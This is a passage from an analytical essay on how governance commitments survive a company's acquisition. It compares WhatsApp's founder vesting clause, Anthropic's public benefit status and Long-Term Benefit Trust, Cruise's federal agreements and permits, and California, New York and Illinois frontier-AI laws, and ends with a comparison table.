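Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. WhatsApp's founders, Brian Acton and Jan Koum, disliked advertising and had promised users to keep it out. Acton told Forbes in 2018 that their contracts gave them their Facebook shares over four years, but entitled them to all the remaining shares at once if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp in ways they had not agreed to.

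Acton left in 2017 after a dispute over targeted advertising and tried to use the clause. Facebook's lawyers answered that the company had only been exploring ways to make money and had not yet implemented any. Acton decided not to fight and gave up shares worth about $850 million. Koum announced his departure the following spring. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, introduced advertising in part of WhatsApp in 2025.

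The clause could have made it more expensive for Facebook to break the promise, but it could not have prevented it. If Acton had won, he would have received the $850 million and WhatsApp's users nothing. Facebook would also have lost a reason to keep him, and he would have had less reason to stay and argue. The clause expired once the founders had their shares, but users might have wanted the promise to last as long as the app.

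A safety clause modeled on WhatsApp's would have the same weaknesses. A founder whose shares vest early if the parent skips a safety review can profit from the skipped review, and the parent can dispute whether it skipped one. WhatsApp's clause left Facebook room to argue about when exploring a plan became carrying it out. A precise trigger would help, such as carrying paying passengers before the safety chief has signed a specified document.

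### What a public benefit corporation has to do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is one. Its charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

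This duty mainly protects directors who choose caution. They can put AI safety ahead of shareholder value without losing a lawsuit to investors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. But the duty does not require caution. Directors who release a risky model can say they weighed the risk against the benefits, and a court would rarely second-guess them. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the company's filing for its share offering gives the company "wiggle room" on the promise.

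Anthropic is a Delaware company, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public harmed by the company cannot sue it for breaching this duty.

An acquisition would further weaken the duty to the public. A parent that buys all the shares becomes the only shareholder, so only it could sue the subsidiary for neglecting the public. It could also replace the directors or vote to drop the public purpose. The corporate form therefore gives directors a lawful reason to refuse a bad offer, but does little to restrain the buyer once they accept one.

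Supporters of public benefit corporations often cite Ben & Jerry's as a company whose directors had to sell because the law put shareholders first. Page and Katz (2012), in *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry*, dispute this, arguing that the company had strong legal defences against a takeover. If they are right, the directors were already free to refuse the sale, as they would have been in a public benefit corporation.

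### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic has added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors.

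Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Under the structure in its filing, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven founders can elect the other three. The founders together have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the source of these votes as a single special share. If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders.

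The trust can choose and remove only three of its four directors on its own. When it nominates the fourth, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Three directors are a minority on the seven-member board, so in a serious conflict the trust might need the support of the committee or the employees to control the board. This gives employees a check on trustees who behave badly, but employees who own shares could lose money if the trust slowed the company down.

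A takeover would be difficult because a merger normally needs approval from both the board and shareholders with a majority of the votes. Outside investors could not force a sale if the founders or a board majority loyal to the trust objected. If the founders and the board agreed to sell, the sale terms would determine whether the trust kept any power under the new parent company.

The trust has no known power to order a particular test or stop a particular launch. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The known way to do this is to appoint directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, which would be slow.

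Outsiders have also asked whether shareholders could abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the company's charter in October and found no such power. The charter required the trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one. But the agreement governing the trust was not public, and loops presumed that it would let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. That analysis predates the charter changes made for the offering.

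Legal authority may not be enough to enforce a governance decision, as OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows. Its board had clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his staff, so the board risked being left with a company that had no employees. Anthropic's trust could face the same threat if it removed a popular chief executive, but it has not yet been publicly tested in this way.

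Investors may add to the pressure. Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience while it loses billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise billions more.

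### The two agreements that bound Cruise

After Cruise filed incomplete reports about its October 2023 crash, it had to accept two sets of obligations that neither it nor GM could cancel. One was a consent order with the federal regulator, NHTSA, dated 30 September 2024. The order had a two-year term, which NHTSA could extend by a year. Cruise also paid $1.5 million.

The reporting requirements mattered more than the money. Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports and tell NHTSA how many vehicles it was running, how far they drove and whether anyone was at the wheel. It also had to summarise software updates that could affect the driving, report traffic violations, and disclose the benchmarks it used to judge whether its operations were safe. Disclosing the benchmarks addressed the gap in GM's promise to make safety Cruise's "gating metric", since someone outside the company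 would now see the measure. Cruise and NHTSA had to meet every quarter, and a final report was due 90 days before the two years ended.

The deferred prosecution agreement followed in November 2024. Prosecutors had charged Cruise with giving a federal agency a false record to influence an investigation, and agreed to defer the charge for three years. In return, Cruise admitted responsibility, paid a $500,000 fine, and promised to cooperate with investigators, set up a Safety Compliance Program and report on it every year, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. If Cruise breaks the agreement, prosecutors can pursue the original charge using facts Cruise has already admitted.

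When Cruise signed the consent order, its safety chief, Steve Kenner, said he looked forward to working with NHTSA "as our operations progress" (quoted in Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). Ten weeks later GM stopped funding the robotaxis. Many of the figures Cruise had to report, such as driverless miles, would then have fallen to zero.

Both agreements are with Cruise, which still existed as a wholly owned subsidiary when GM absorbed its engineers in February 2025. Cruise therefore presumably remained responsible for complying, but GM decided who did the work and how much to spend on it. It is not publicly known who at GM now writes the reports. It is also unclear whether NHTSA used its option to extend the order, which would otherwise have ended around 30 September 2026. The deferred prosecution agreement should run until about November 2027.

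These agreements survived a change of control that ended Cruise's independence, which none of the private terms described here has clearly done. But the agreements concerned only Cruise's honesty and its robotaxis, and they probably would not cover the same engineers' work on GM's personal cars. GM has its own duty to report crashes to NHTSA, but Cruise's conduct did not oblige GM to set up a Safety Compliance Program for its "eyes-off" driving.

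### Permits that a regulator can take away

A regulator can suspend a permit much faster than prosecutors can reach an agreement with a company. California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash, whereas the consent order took almost a year. The DMV did not have to prove a crime or negotiate a settlement first. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before it could return to the road, and each day of waiting cost the company money.

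The owner cannot change a permit's conditions alone or escape them by paying a founder. A federal exemption like Zoox's works similarly, because NHTSA has to authorise fleet growth and can set conditions each time. In both cases, the regulator makes a decision while the company is seeking its approval, which is when the company has the most reason to be open.

Enforcing a permit still depends on what the regulator knows. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and might otherwise have left the permit in place for longer. Permits also exist only where a law requires them. Aurora launched its driverless trucks in Texas based on its own safety case, and an American AI company needs no permit to release a chatbot.

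### How state AI laws follow a developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose continuing duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

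New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Because the law requires these audits, a developer's owner will not be able to abolish them, unlike DeepMind's health review panel, which the company could close at three days' notice.

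SB 53 has no separate rule for a change of ownership, but an acquisition can add to a startup's duties under the law. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share an owner with it. Suppose a startup with revenue of $80 million trains a model above the computing threshold. It is exempt from the strictest duties while it is independent. If a company with revenue of $200 billion buys it, their combined revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, and the startup has to publish and follow a framework.

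In a licence-and-hire deal, by contrast, the buyer does not control the startup, so the buyer's revenue does not count towards the startup's total. Character.AI never earned more than $5.3 million a month, or about $64 million a year, so it would have stayed well below the threshold after Google hired its founders. Google has its own duties under the law, but they concern its own models.

A new parent can also rewrite the startup's framework, for example by lowering a testing threshold the founders set. Under SB 53, however, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework. These rules give outsiders more information than they had at DeepMind, where the 2014 terms were secret from the start.

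None of the three states is known to require a buyer to get approval before taking over an AI developer. New York does require large developers to register, which should at least help officials notice a change of owner.

The laws also cover only extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages teenagers to stop eating would probably not qualify, however many it harmed in total, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

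### What strict terms can cost

A term precise enough to enforce can become outdated. A sale contract signed in 2020 might have required an outside review of every language model above a certain size. Developers have since learned to make smaller models far more capable, so the clause might now require reviews of harmless models and exempt dangerous ones. Hassabis gave a similar reason for losing faith in charters written years in advance.

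The Ben & Jerry's agreement avoided part of this problem by giving the board authority over a social mission with objectives "as they may evolve", instead of a fixed list of causes. State laws are similarly flexible when they let developers revise their frameworks in public. But flexible terms depend much more on the people who interpret them, who may have interests of their own.

Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has accused Anuradha Mittal, the former chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, of abusive and discriminatory behaviour and of creating a toxic culture. Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. According to the foundation's brief, an audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing, but Unilever has refused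 to hand over the report.

Even if every accusation were true, that would not justify letting the owner choose who sits on an independent board. The sale contract could let an arbitrator remove a director for proven misconduct. It could also narrow the board's remit, since directors who can veto a launch only on safety grounds have less opportunity to pursue other causes.

Founders also worry that buyers will pay less for a company they cannot fully control, or walk away. Grossman and Hart's theory supports this worry, because residual control is part of what a buyer pays for. Alphabet ended its talks with DeepMind rather than give up that control. But Unilever paid about 24 times Ben & Jerry's 1999 operating income, which does not look like a heavy discount. In their brief, the directors say Unilever won the bidding by offering the independent board. Nobody knows what Unilever would have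 paid without the board, and an ice cream company's political statements may cost a parent less than a veto over its most valuable AI model.

Startups that need money quickly are in the worst position to insist on such terms. A buyer that dislikes the terms can also hire the staff without buying the company, so that the company's promises don't bind the buyer. Public rules reduce the startup's bargaining problem because every bidder has to follow them, so none gains an advantage by refusing. But they reduce the problem of buyers hiring the staff instead only if they also cover the company that does the hiring.

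### The terms compared

| Term | Who can enforce it | What triggers it | Can the owner change it alone? | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben & Jerry's board's authority over mission and brand | Not the independent directors in the company's name, under the 2026 ruling | A decision the board considers harmful to the mission or brand | Not on paper, but Magnum changed who could sit on the board | No end date |
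| Limit on removing Ben & Jerry's directors | Anyone who was a director just before the breach | Removal without a written request from a majority of that class of directors | Disputed; the directors can still challenge Magnum's eligibility rules | No end date |
| Early payment of WhatsApp's founders | The founders | Making money from the app without their consent | No, but it can pay and proceed | Until the founders had received all their shares, after four years |
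| Public benefit corporation's duty | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors' failure to balance profit and public purpose | Yes, if it owns all the shares | Until shareholders drop the public purpose |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by electing and removing directors | No trigger needed | Not under the October 2026 charter; the trust agreement was not public | No known end date |
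| Cruise's consent order | NHTSA | In force from signing | No | Two years from September 2024, with an optional third |
| Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement | Federal prosecutors | A breach allows them to pursue the charge | No | Three years from November 2024 |
| Driverless permit | The state regulator | A finding that the cars endanger the public, among other grounds | No | Until it expires or the regulator withdraws it |
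| Zoox's vehicle exemption | NHTSA | A breach of its conditions, or a request to expand | No | Two years, to July 2028 |
| State AI laws | State authorities | The developer's size, the model's training and any serious incident | It can rewrite its safety framework, but in California must publish the change and its reasons | Until lawmakers repeal or override them |
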